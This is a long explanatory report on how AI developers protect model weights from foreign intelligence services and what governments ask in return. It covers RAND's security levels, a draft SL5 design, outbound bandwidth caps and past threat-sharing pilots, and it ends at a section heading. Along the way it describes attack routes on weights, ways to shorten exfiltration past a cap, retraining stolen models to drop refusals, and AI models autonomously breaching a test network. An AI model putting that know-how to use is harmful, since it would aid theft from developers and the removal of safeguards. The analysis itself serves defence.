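# What AI developers give up to governments in return for protecting model weights

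## Model weights, the spies who want them and what governments offer

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A company trains a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. The resulting weights are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model.

Private companies, known as developers or labs, hold the model weights for the most capable AI systems, and foreign intelligence services want copies. Governments can help developers keep those services out. They also ask developers to get security clearances for staff, accept inspections, provide access to unreleased models and sometimes give the government a say in how they use their own technology. AI has few precedents for such deals, so negotiators look mostly to defence contractors and cloud companies, which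 have faced similar demands for much longer.

### What a thief gets

The usual starting point on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. It explains the attraction of weights by comparing the cost of training a model, which a thief avoids, with the cost of running it, which a thief still has to pay. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million, and training Gemini Ultra cost Google nearly $200 million. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

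The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into. That is a much smaller secret, more employees know it, and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights. A thief could instead steal know-how, but *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen training recipe helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to follow it, while a stolen weight file works at once.

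A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its model. When customers use a model over the internet, the developer runs it on machines it controls and can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. It can do none of this when the copy runs on someone else's computers, and whoever holds the copy can retrain it to stop refusing requests. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their time, citing Meta's language model in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither leak is known to have involved a foreign intelligence service.

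Protection would be simpler if there were only one copy. RAND considers five places where a developer has to guard a model:

- the cluster of machines that trains it
- the research environment, where staff modify trained models
- the machines that serve the company's own employees
- the machines that answer outside customers through an API, an interface that returns the model's outputs without handing over the weights
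- the premises of other organisations that run the model for themselves

Many of these machines belong to cloud companies. In a statement to VentureBeat for *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI named Microsoft as its technology partner and said it sells access through an API so that weights and source code "remain controlled". Any serious plan for protecting weights therefore involves the cloud host, as well as any government or private customer that keeps the model on its own premises. Copies can also end up on staff machines, and RAND's five security levels prohibit this only from the second level up.

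Weight files for leading models run to terabytes, which makes them easier to protect. An attacker needs time and bandwidth to extract one, and a defender can watch for the traffic or throttle it. Size doesn't protect a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorise.

### Who wants them

American officials talk mostly about China. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that China's Ministry of State Security is now "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told another House committee about a campaign that combines hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and commercial investment, according to IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets*. Mahmood (2026), of the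 America First Policy Institute, told Congress that China must increasingly compete by illegitimate means because it is short of capital, talent and semiconductors.

AI companies appear to take the threat of espionage seriously. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic also told investors that people with false identities have applied for jobs there and that it expects more of them.

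All this is good evidence of interest and attempts, but it doesn't show that a state has stolen a leading model's weights. The most specific official accusation concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities without touching the weights. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six China-based firms had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND includes distillation among the attack routes because its definition of theft covers mimicry. But locked data centres and vetted engineers do little against an attacker who uses the model as a customer.

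### Thirty-eight ways in, five levels of defence

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists, and listed 38 ways an attacker could get a developer's weights. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting an unpatched flaw, tricking an employee out of a password, planting a weakness in encryption software or finding a badly guarded second copy. A few are peculiar to AI, such as a prompt that causes the serving software to run an attacker's code. Others include picking up stray signals from electronic equipment, walking into a building, corrupting a supplier, bribing an engineer and even taking over the site by military force. Strong defences against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defences against another, because each kind can give access to the weights on its own.

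RAND then grades attackers by how many people and how much time and money they have, and matches each grade with a security level (SL) that should stop those attackers. The budgets below are upper limits, taken from the reprint by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | One defence added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur, such as a hobbyist trying targets at random | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor authentication |
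| SL2 | Professional hacker looking for an easy opening | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or disgruntled employee | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | Staff reach weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence service on a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state powers | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave |
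| SL5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus state powers | Weights on a completely isolated network |

The same country can appear in both of the last two rows. The top states can run more than 100 SL4-grade operations a year but only a handful of SL5-grade ones, so a developer choosing between those levels is guessing how high a priority its weights are for a foreign intelligence service.

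These grades are based on expert judgement rather than measurement, and they are less certain at the higher levels. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. On the upper levels, some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted the number in the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A developer that agrees to "meet SL4" is committing to a list of measures that nobody has publicly shown to work against a real intelligence service.

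Much of the upper half of the scale comes from rules that the US government wrote for its suppliers and its own secrets. For SL3, RAND calls for the security controls that defence contractors follow. For SL4 it adds the strictest standard for cloud services sold to federal agencies, and for SL5 it adds protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information. A company can adopt many of these measures without an agreement with the government, but in 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), RAND is more hopeful about purpose-built sites with tight operating limits. However, Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, describes assessments that still place OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3.

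### The agencies across the table

No single American agency has the job of protecting AI developers from spies. Defense One reported that the White House has directed national security agencies to help but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum research. A developer therefore deals with several agencies and should know which of them collect intelligence, because those that do may use what they learn about a model or network for their own purposes.

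The National Security Agency (NSA) collects intelligence by intercepting foreign communications and breaking codes, and it also advises on defence. Those two jobs can conflict, because a software flaw is more useful to a code-breaker while nobody has fixed it. An executive order of June 2, 2026 also has the agency's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models" after classified tests of their cyber abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

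The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects intelligence too, mainly inside the United States, where it investigates crime and foreign espionage. A developer that suspects an employee of working for a foreign intelligence service would call the FBI, which can seek search warrants and make arrests.

The remaining three do not spy abroad. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests AI models. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) decides which people and companies may handle classified information. It also gathers reports of suspicious approaches from the companies it oversees, so it has some intelligence, mostly from those companies.

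A developer that would rather deal with a civilian cybersecurity agency than a spy agency may not be able to choose. Under the June order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly design the arrangements for early government access to models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). All three also have a role in a new AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the Treasury leads under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

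Letting any government agency in carries some risk. RAND's list of 38 routes to stealing weights includes access that the company has approved. Most of RAND's analysis assumes the thief is foreign, but RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating domestically.

### What a state can offer and what it may ask

| What the state can offer | Who would provide it | What the state may ask for |
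|---|---|---|
| Warnings about who is attacking and how | NSA, FBI, CISA | Clearances for staff who read the classified parts |
| Vetting of staff and owners | DCSA | Personal and ownership records; limits on who may do sensitive work |
| Investigation of a suspected spy or theft | FBI | Prompt reports, logs, entry to systems and premises |
| Technical help with defences | NSA, CISA | Inspection and detailed knowledge of the network |
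| No particular service | NSA, CAISI, military customers | Access to models before release; a say over research and use |

In the first four rows, the government's request follows more or less from its offer. Officials may not show a classified report to someone without a clearance, and investigators can do little without logs. What developers must give up still varies within these rows. For example, anyone could read the September warning about distillation without a clearance.

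Unlike the other rows, the last row covers things the government doesn't need in order to catch a spy. It can do that without testing the developer's next model or deciding who may use the current one. An official may have good reasons, unrelated to catching spies, to want these things, but a developer told that they are a condition of help can fairly ask why.

Mehta quotes two former officials who disagree on whether the government should offer developers help or require more of them. Brianna Rosen, who served on the National Security Council, wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with developers. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen's proposal leaves room for a bargain, which the government would not need if it imposed requirements.

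### Traded, contractual or imposed

A concession is anything a developer gives a state, such as access, information, control over staff or a say in model releases. Two companies can make the same concession for different reasons, and what others can learn from each case depends on the reason. The simplest way to find the reason is to ask what the company would have lost by refusing.

A *traded* concession is one that a developer makes in return for protection. For example, a developer might put its security staff through clearance so that the NSA can brief them about a hacking group. If it declined, it would lose only the briefing.

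A *contractual* concession is a condition of a sale. A firm that supplies the US military accepts the Pentagon's security rules because it would lose the work if it refused. The rules may well make the firm's own secrets safer too, but the government wrote them to protect government information.

An *imposed* concession is one required by a law or legal order, with a penalty for refusal. Anthropic's warning about applicants with false identities is a mild example. It appeared in the company's filing with the US securities regulator, and securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose serious risks. Anthropic got no help against spies in exchange.

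Most of the concessions on record are contractual or imposed. A developer that uses them to judge how much to concede for protection will give up too much, because the contractor that opened its network to inspectors received revenue for doing so.

The June order is hard to classify. Under it, developers may give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The terms quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* include confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements. Those terms protect the model while the government has access to it, which is narrower than helping the developer defend against foreign spies. The order also disclaims mandatory licensing, so formally a developer can refuse without penalty.

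Early access is voluntary under the order, but it may not be in practice. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened the agency's recent dealings over AI to a secret regulatory regime. If a developer agrees to early access because it fears what the government will do otherwise, the concession is closer to an imposed one.

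## Can a developer stop a state's spies on its own?

A developer probably can't stop a state's spies on its own if the state wants the weights badly enough, but it can do a great deal against criminals and ordinary state operations. It should know what its own defences can stop before it offers a government anything in return for help. To find out, it has to decide which attacker it wants to stop, list the ways that attacker could reach the weights, score its defences against each one, and test whether they work.

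### Choosing the attacker

The most detailed public plan for stopping the strongest attacker is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 to work out how AI developers could reach RAND's highest security level. The plan assumes an attacker at the top of RAND's scale, a state that puts about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion into the theft over several years. These people have expertise years ahead of anything public and can use access the state has built up over decades. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former NSA cybersecurity director contributed, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

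The plan is meant mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. At that point the model may be worth more doing research inside the company than serving customers, and a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage it. Much of the design makes sense only for a model used internally, because it allows no connection to the public internet. A developer that sells access to its best model online would find that model harder to protect.

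When Anthropic strengthened its defences in May 2025, it designed them to stop attackers much weaker than a state's spies. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) covers criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by state-sponsored groups. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, and employees who have or can request access to the systems that process weights, who are best placed to steal the weights. According to Anthropic's policy history (2026), the company had widened the exclusion for insiders that month.

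Anthropic drew the line there because it was mainly worried about people with basic scientific training using a model to make biological or chemical weapons, and most such people cannot carry out a state-level theft. But those protections are not evidence that Anthropic could stop a foreign intelligence service.

### Listing the routes and scoring the defences

RAND's list of 38 routes to the weights is a good checklist. Anthropic used a list of six, arranged by stage of attack. An attacker first gets in through a staff device, a supplier, a physical break-in or a cloud service, then expands that access until it reaches the weights, and finally moves the data out. This arrangement helps because a developer that misses the first stage can still stop the theft at a later one.

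Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a method for this scoring in their study of how to protect AI know-how. They asked experts how feasible each route was for each grade of attacker and how far defences would reduce the risk, then compared the two to get a "gap score". A developer can do the same with its own security staff and a few outsiders. It should focus most on the largest gap, since the average can be good even when one route is undefended. It should also note who could close each gap, because for some gaps that will be someone outside the company.

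The scores are still opinions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, and those from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the value of some physical protections that former intelligence staff considered essential.

### The strongest design on paper

Thiergart and colleagues start by disconnecting the machines used to develop, train and internally run the model from every outside network (an "air gap"). Staff can work from several sites, but only over encrypted links. Each link uses two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

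This network contains smaller zones called weight enclaves. These hold only machines that need the weights, such as those that train the model, run it or study its internals. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no network connection to any other enclave. Programs must be tested and cryptographically signed before they run there, and researchers cannot write and run code interactively. Experiments, including those that an AI model designs and codes, run in confined spaces elsewhere on the isolated network.

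These rules would be awkward for a developer that trains one model across several data centres. Anything too large for an enclave's outbound connection has to travel on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible. They speculate that couriers could carry a day's worth of training updates between sites.

Accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, have to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Data reaches the chip encrypted, and the chip decrypts it internally and encrypts it again before sending it out. The chip also rejects unsigned code, resists tampering, encrypts its traffic with other chips and proves its identity with a key that the manufacturer built in.

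A developer cannot add these features to chips it has already bought. Chip makers have to include them in the design, so customers need to ask for them years in advance. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for some of this protection, and that commercial chip makers do not promise that their chips will resist physical attacks. Signed code is also vulnerable, because an attacker might combine several approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. A developer could reduce that risk without the chip maker's help by bundling operations into larger units and checking that the bundles don't leak, though this would complicate the engineering.

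The rooms follow the US intelligence community's rules for places where it keeps secrets. They have no windows unless a safety code requires them, staff enter through vestibules with interlocking doors, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that can reveal what it is processing. The racks in weight enclaves therefore need shielding that weakens those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. Two authorised people must be present in these rooms at all times, and critical operations on the weights need approval from two people.

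| Part of the design | What a company can buy or build | What chip makers must supply | Where the state may have to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Separate sites and cabling; two commercial encryption devices on each link | Nothing specific | Stronger encryption devices certified by the NSA |
| Weight enclaves | Signed-code rules; hardware that caps outbound data | Chips that run only signed code | Nothing specific |
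| Accelerators | Inspection of samples; checked bundles of operations | Memory isolation, built-in keys, encrypted links, tamper protection | Access to a vetted chip-manufacturing programme |
| Secure rooms | Construction, shielding, alarms, vestibules | Nothing specific | Independent accreditation |
| Staff | Background checks, monitoring, two-person rules | Nothing specific | Deeper vetting |

Thiergart and colleagues are most doubtful about staff vetting. They say private background checks have inherent limits and that companies may need government involvement to vet people well enough to guard against a state's spies. They also ask whether it means much for a company's own security chief to certify its secure rooms, as the draft allows.

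The NSA-certified encryption devices and the chip-manufacturing programme are normally open only to companies that work for the government, so a developer that wants them may have to become a contractor and accept contract terms that have little to do with protecting weights.

All this comes from a first draft, which covers only the measures that take years to prepare. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

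### What a bandwidth cap buys

The cap on outbound data works because weight files are much larger than most of what researchers need from a model. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can transfer them in about 27 minutes, while one that carries 1 megabit a second takes about 185 days. The slower connection can still carry roughly 20,000 words of plain text every second, which is plenty for many kinds of research.

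Thiergart and colleagues don't recommend a particular limit, and the right one depends on how patient the attacker is. The attacker they describe works for years, so it could wait 185 days. To make the theft take three years, the developer would have to cut the limit to about 170 kilobits a second.

The attacker can also shorten the theft. Storing each weight less precisely might shrink the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, and cut the transfer time from 185 days to 46. If the developer keeps the model in four enclaves, each with its own 1-megabit connection, an attacker inside all four could take a quarter of the file from each. Together, the two methods would cut the time to less than 12 days.

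So the cap mainly gives the developer time to notice a theft. Anthropic had a preliminary version running in May 2025 and hopes to lower its limits until an attacker would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It also found that setting limits required learning what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its monitoring.

Delaying a theft also makes the stolen model less valuable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that freely downloadable models trailed the best models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and that the gap has since narrowed. A spy who needs six months to extract a model might do almost as well by downloading a free one, although AISI warns that free models may not match the latest jumps in ability.

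### What gets past the cap

The cap doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive. The design calls for drives to move data between enclaves when a transfer is too big for the network. The data on a stolen drive is protected only if the encryption keys are kept elsewhere. The cap also can't protect copies outside the enclaves, such as one that a customer runs on its own premises.

Know-how is small enough to send over any useful connection. A training program of 50,000 lines is roughly 2 megabytes, which a 1-megabit-per-second connection would carry in about 16 seconds. Some ideas are much shorter. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that a breakthrough like the attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

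Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal know-how. Most are also ways to steal weights, but six are new, including reading over someone's shoulder, exploiting former employees and coaxing a researcher into saying too much. Their experts thought even an amateur could manage some of the 44, because those depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

The main defence against leaks of know-how is to divide it into compartments so that no employee can give away all of it. At modest levels of protection, this means sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. At the highest level, nobody works in more than one of the top compartments, researchers cannot work on protected ideas from home, their travel is restricted and the company may house them on site. In *Security*, a talk given a year before the draft standard, Thiergart (2025) warned that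 the extreme compartments typical of government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. A company could therefore protect its weights very well and still lose the methods for making the next model.

As an example of theft, Thiergart's talk described a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Neither the talk nor RAND's count of leaked models includes a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights by a state. That isn't very reassuring, because a good intelligence service tries to leave no trace, and a company that discovers a theft may not announce it.

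### What developers have promised

Anthropic had already built some of the simpler parts of the SL5 design by May 2025. Besides the outbound limits, it required any employee who wanted access to weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. It also blocked unapproved software on staff devices. These were among more than 100 new controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related jobs. Anthropic said it might eventually have to move its weights onto isolated networks, and that the outbound limits were a step in that direction.

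Anthropic's promises about future models have become looser. Earlier versions of its voluntary safety framework committed it to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of the framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in February and separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Those recommendations include security at roughly SL4 for models that could significantly help expert teams make novel biological or chemical weapons, or that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

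Anthropic's plan for models that automate research includes "moonshot" projects to find new ways of resisting the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic also intends to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. It makes a firmer promise to delay development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor with a highly capable model. It would delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk.

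Later updates added no deadline for any RAND level. In April 2026 Anthropic said that it had launched the moonshot projects and replaced the goal of starting them with more detailed goals. Its summaries of the changes up to version 3.3, dated May 26, include no commitment to reach SL4 or SL5.

Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry be able to argue that weight theft would not help anyone cause a catastrophe, including groups backed by top-tier states. It says this would probably take security level 4 (SL4) on RAND's five-level scale. But SL4 isn't meant to stop a state that makes the theft a top priority. That would take SL5, which RAND considered out of reach in 2024.

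OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI said during preliminary tests of its model Astra that it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

That threshold concerns the harm a model could do, but OpenAI has also tightened security around its own training. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. The pause was not a response to spies, but Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against a misbehaving model to overlap substantially with defences against states, so some of the work should help with both.

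Outside estimates of developers' security levels are low. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. Thiergart called this a personal estimate, since companies do not publish their level. The assessments that Mehta described in 2026 still put OpenAI and Anthropic no higher than SL3.

### A well-defended network falls for $168

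On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It describes a test in which three OpenAI models tried, without human help, to break into a cyber range that simulated a well-defended company network. In April, a model had become the first to complete an easier AISI range, which simulated a small, weakly defended company.

Zero Energy was meant to be much harder than earlier ranges and, unlike them, had no deliberate weak path for the models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

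| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

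The setup helped the attackers. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse such work. Zero Energy was a corporate network, with no air-gapped enclave and no 185-day wait to get the data out. The test is bad news for a developer whose weights can be reached from its office network, but it is much weaker evidence about one that has built the SL5 design.

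Other tests suggest that the strongest targets are still harder to break into. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, measured how often models could find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. However, SecurityWeek reported that in OpenAI's own tests Astra combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system, so systems described as hardened may still be vulnerable.

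### Do cheap AI attackers or AI defenders gain more?

RAND assumes in its scale that skill costs money. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra attack on a network like Zero Energy costs $168, so an amateur with the scale's $1,000 budget could afford five, and a professional hacker with $10,000 could afford 59.

Those attackers would need a model that will help with cyberattacks. OpenAI said that Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to trick it into doing so, so it fails to refuse about one in twelve. Anyone who stole the weights could remove the refusals altogether, which would make the next theft easier.

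Cheap attacks matter less to a state that already employs 1,000 specialists, but AI could let those specialists do more. If a shortage of experts limits the top states to a handful of SL5-grade operations a year, good AI hackers would raise that limit. Those states might then put their full effort into stealing weights that were not previously among their top priorities.

AI cyber capabilities are improving quickly compared with the time it takes to build a secure facility. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber task a model can reliably finish had been doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, AISI's estimate was eight months. If the faster pace continued for two more years, models would handle tasks more than 30 times as long by the time the first SL5 facilities could open. Nobody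 knows whether it will continue, but a developer that designs a facility around today's attackers is taking a risk.

Defenders also have advantages. A developer gets its own new model before anyone else and can run it without safeguards. It can give the model source code and network plans that an outsider would have to steal, and it can use the model to attack its own systems again after every repair for a few hundred dollars. Models often refuse to help other defenders with legitimate security work. In August 2026 OpenAI responded by offering vetted defenders a less restricted model called GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

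For now, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders on ordinary company networks. An attacker needs only one flaw, while the defender has to find and repair every serious one without breaking the systems that staff depend on. A weight enclave should favour the defender, because it runs little software and the developer approves all of it. AI could check that software thoroughly, but it could do little about a bribed engineer or a chip altered at the factory.

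### The case for going it alone, and the case against

The best argument for independence is that a developer only has to protect a few rooms, and only for as long as the model inside them is worth stealing. The specifications for secure rooms and shielding are public, and contractors can build to them. Chip makers are private companies with good reason to listen to customers who spend billions. Government methods may also suit AI developers badly. Thiergart thinks US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, which relies heavily on foreign researchers and could not replace some of them. A developer that works alone also avoids the risk of giving a government access and later regretting it.

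Below SL5, that argument holds up well. Even Thiergart, who wants much more cooperation between companies and the state, said only SL5 requires it. Know-how may be harder for a developer to protect alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some protections for it could need government help from the fourth level up.

The argument that a developer can't stop a state on its own is stronger at SL5. A state can recruit an employee years before the theft or put pressure on a relative abroad, and a private background check may find nothing. It can also alter a chip during manufacture, which the developer may miss because it inspects only a sample of its chips. Nor can a developer find out whether its defences would work. It can hire good testers and run the newest AI models against its own network, but by definition the SL5 attacker uses methods that the public doesn't know about. Only another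 intelligence service could test the defences realistically, and Thiergart has suggested that the US intelligence agencies do this.

Competition also discourages a developer from adopting SL5 alone, because SL5 would slow its research and it may fall behind rivals that don't adopt it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for not committing to its industry recommendations by itself. Help from the NSA would not solve that problem, because the company would still be slower than its competitors. A rule that binds every leading developer might, but that would be an imposed concession, and developers would have no reason to give the government access to their models in return.

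A developer should therefore build the enclaves, limit the outbound connections and set its chip requirements before it starts negotiating with a government. It can pay for these measures itself. If it asks a government for them instead, it may have to accept inspections or give the government early access to its models in return.

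## Which protections only a government can supply

Once a developer has built the defences it can afford, a government can still offer seven kinds of help. The developer needs the state for secret intelligence, secret attack methods, government records and legal force. Security companies and civilian agencies can do much of the rest.

| Kind of help | What only a state can add | Who could do the rest |
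|---|---|---|
| Threat warnings | Intelligence from spying on the attackers | Security companies, cloud hosts, CISA |
| Checks on staff | Searches of government and intelligence records | Background-check firms |
| Counterintelligence investigation | Wiretaps, search warrants, surveillance of foreign spies | The developer's own security team, within the company |
| Testing by state-grade attackers | Attack methods that agencies keep secret | Commercial testers, AI models |
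| Advice on stray signals and hardware tampering | Classified knowledge of what spies can do; unreleased technology | Shielding contractors, chip makers, CAISI |
| Arrest and sanctions | All of it | Nobody, though a company can sue |
| Disruption of the attacker | Breaking into the attacker's machines | Cloud and internet companies, which can close accounts and servers |

### Threat warnings and the pilot of 2011

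An intelligence agency that has broken into a foreign spy service's network may learn which companies the service plans to attack. It can brief those companies and give them "signatures", which are patterns that security software can recognise and block, such as a web address or a fragment of code.

Private companies provide warnings too. Sandra Joyce told a House hearing that Google's threat intelligence group builds "the most complete threat picture" it can to disrupt attackers (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). Such a company learns a great deal from attacks on its own systems and customers, but it is less likely to know about an operation that a spy service is still planning.

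The US government tested classified warnings with about 20 defence contractors in 2011. The NSA supplied signatures, which commercial service providers used to protect the contractors' networks. About halfway through the planned 90 days, deputy defence secretary William Lynn said the pilot had revealed "hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen" and stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions, according to the Pentagon's article *Sharing Intelligence Helps Contractors Strengthen Cyber Defenses*.

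According to press coverage, a less favorable review by Carnegie Mellon University counted 52 detections of malicious activity, of which only two came from NSA data that the companies did not already have. These figures are less certain than a published official count. They don't necessarily contradict Lynn, because one attacker can make many attempts, and Lynn did not say how many of the blocked intrusions the contractors would have caught anyway.

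DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment* concluded that the pilot, which eventually ran for 180 days, had met its goal of sharing threat information effectively. That goal is much easier to meet than catching spies whom nobody else would have caught. According to Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Chief Says DIB Pilot Has Taught DoD*, the head of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, said that contractors had benefited despite early shortcomings in how the government shared its data.

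The pilot became a permanent programme in May 2012, and in 2013 the president ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to open it to all 16 sectors the government considers critical. Progress was slow, as the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) shows. By spring 2014 the programme protected 40 organisations in three sectors through only two service providers. Another 22 companies had signed agreements to become providers or use the data on their own networks, but most lacked the necessary security, and vetting could take eight months.

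The quality of the warnings was also a problem. Three times a week, DHS sent out 50 to 60 indicators that its analysts had reviewed by hand. One of the two providers complained that some were redundant and that most were unclassified and available elsewhere. DHS could not check whether its indicators were unique. The complaint supports the Carnegie Mellon finding, although it is one provider's opinion.

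A leading AI developer should expect a similar result from bulk signatures, because it has a capable security team and its cloud host may be one of the companies with the best private intelligence. But two detections out of 52 could still be worth having if one of them prevented a theft of the weights. A developer most needs the NSA for the occasional specific warning that a foreign service has singled it out.

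The programme's structure could also suit AI developers. The service providers went through the vetting and held the classified indicators, while their customers only had to buy the protection. A developer could therefore benefit from classified indicators through its cloud host without getting security clearances for its own staff. It should still check what information goes back to the government. DHS had said that companies in the pilot would not have to send information to federal agencies, but EPIC (2013), a privacy group that obtained internal documents about the pilot, said the documents contradicted this.

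### What the NSA offers contractors now

The NSA later moved towards services that need less secrecy. In 2020 it tested a system that checks each web address a contractor's computers try to reach and blocks the known malicious ones. The contractor doesn't have to see the list of bad addresses, so its staff don't need clearances. Anne Neuberger, who then led the NSA's cybersecurity work, said the system could cut malware attacks on a network by 92%, according to FCW's *NSA launches pilot program to secure defense contractors* (2020). The pilot was then little more than a month old. Her figure also has the same weakness as Lynn's, since a good commercial filter might have blocked many of the same addresses.

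The NSA now offers this service through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, along with scans for flaws in contractors' internet-facing systems and unclassified threat information. The services are free but meant for companies that work for the Pentagon. The NSA's head of security for the defence industry has helped more than 200 providers find thousands of vulnerabilities, according to Washington Technology, though the NSA puts the defence industrial base at more than 100,000 companies.

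About 80% of those companies are small, and a machine shop with no security staff has much more to gain from a free scan than OpenAI or Anthropic does. A developer that takes a military contract mainly to qualify for these services would be making a contractual concession to get protection it could mostly buy.

### Checking staff and catching spies

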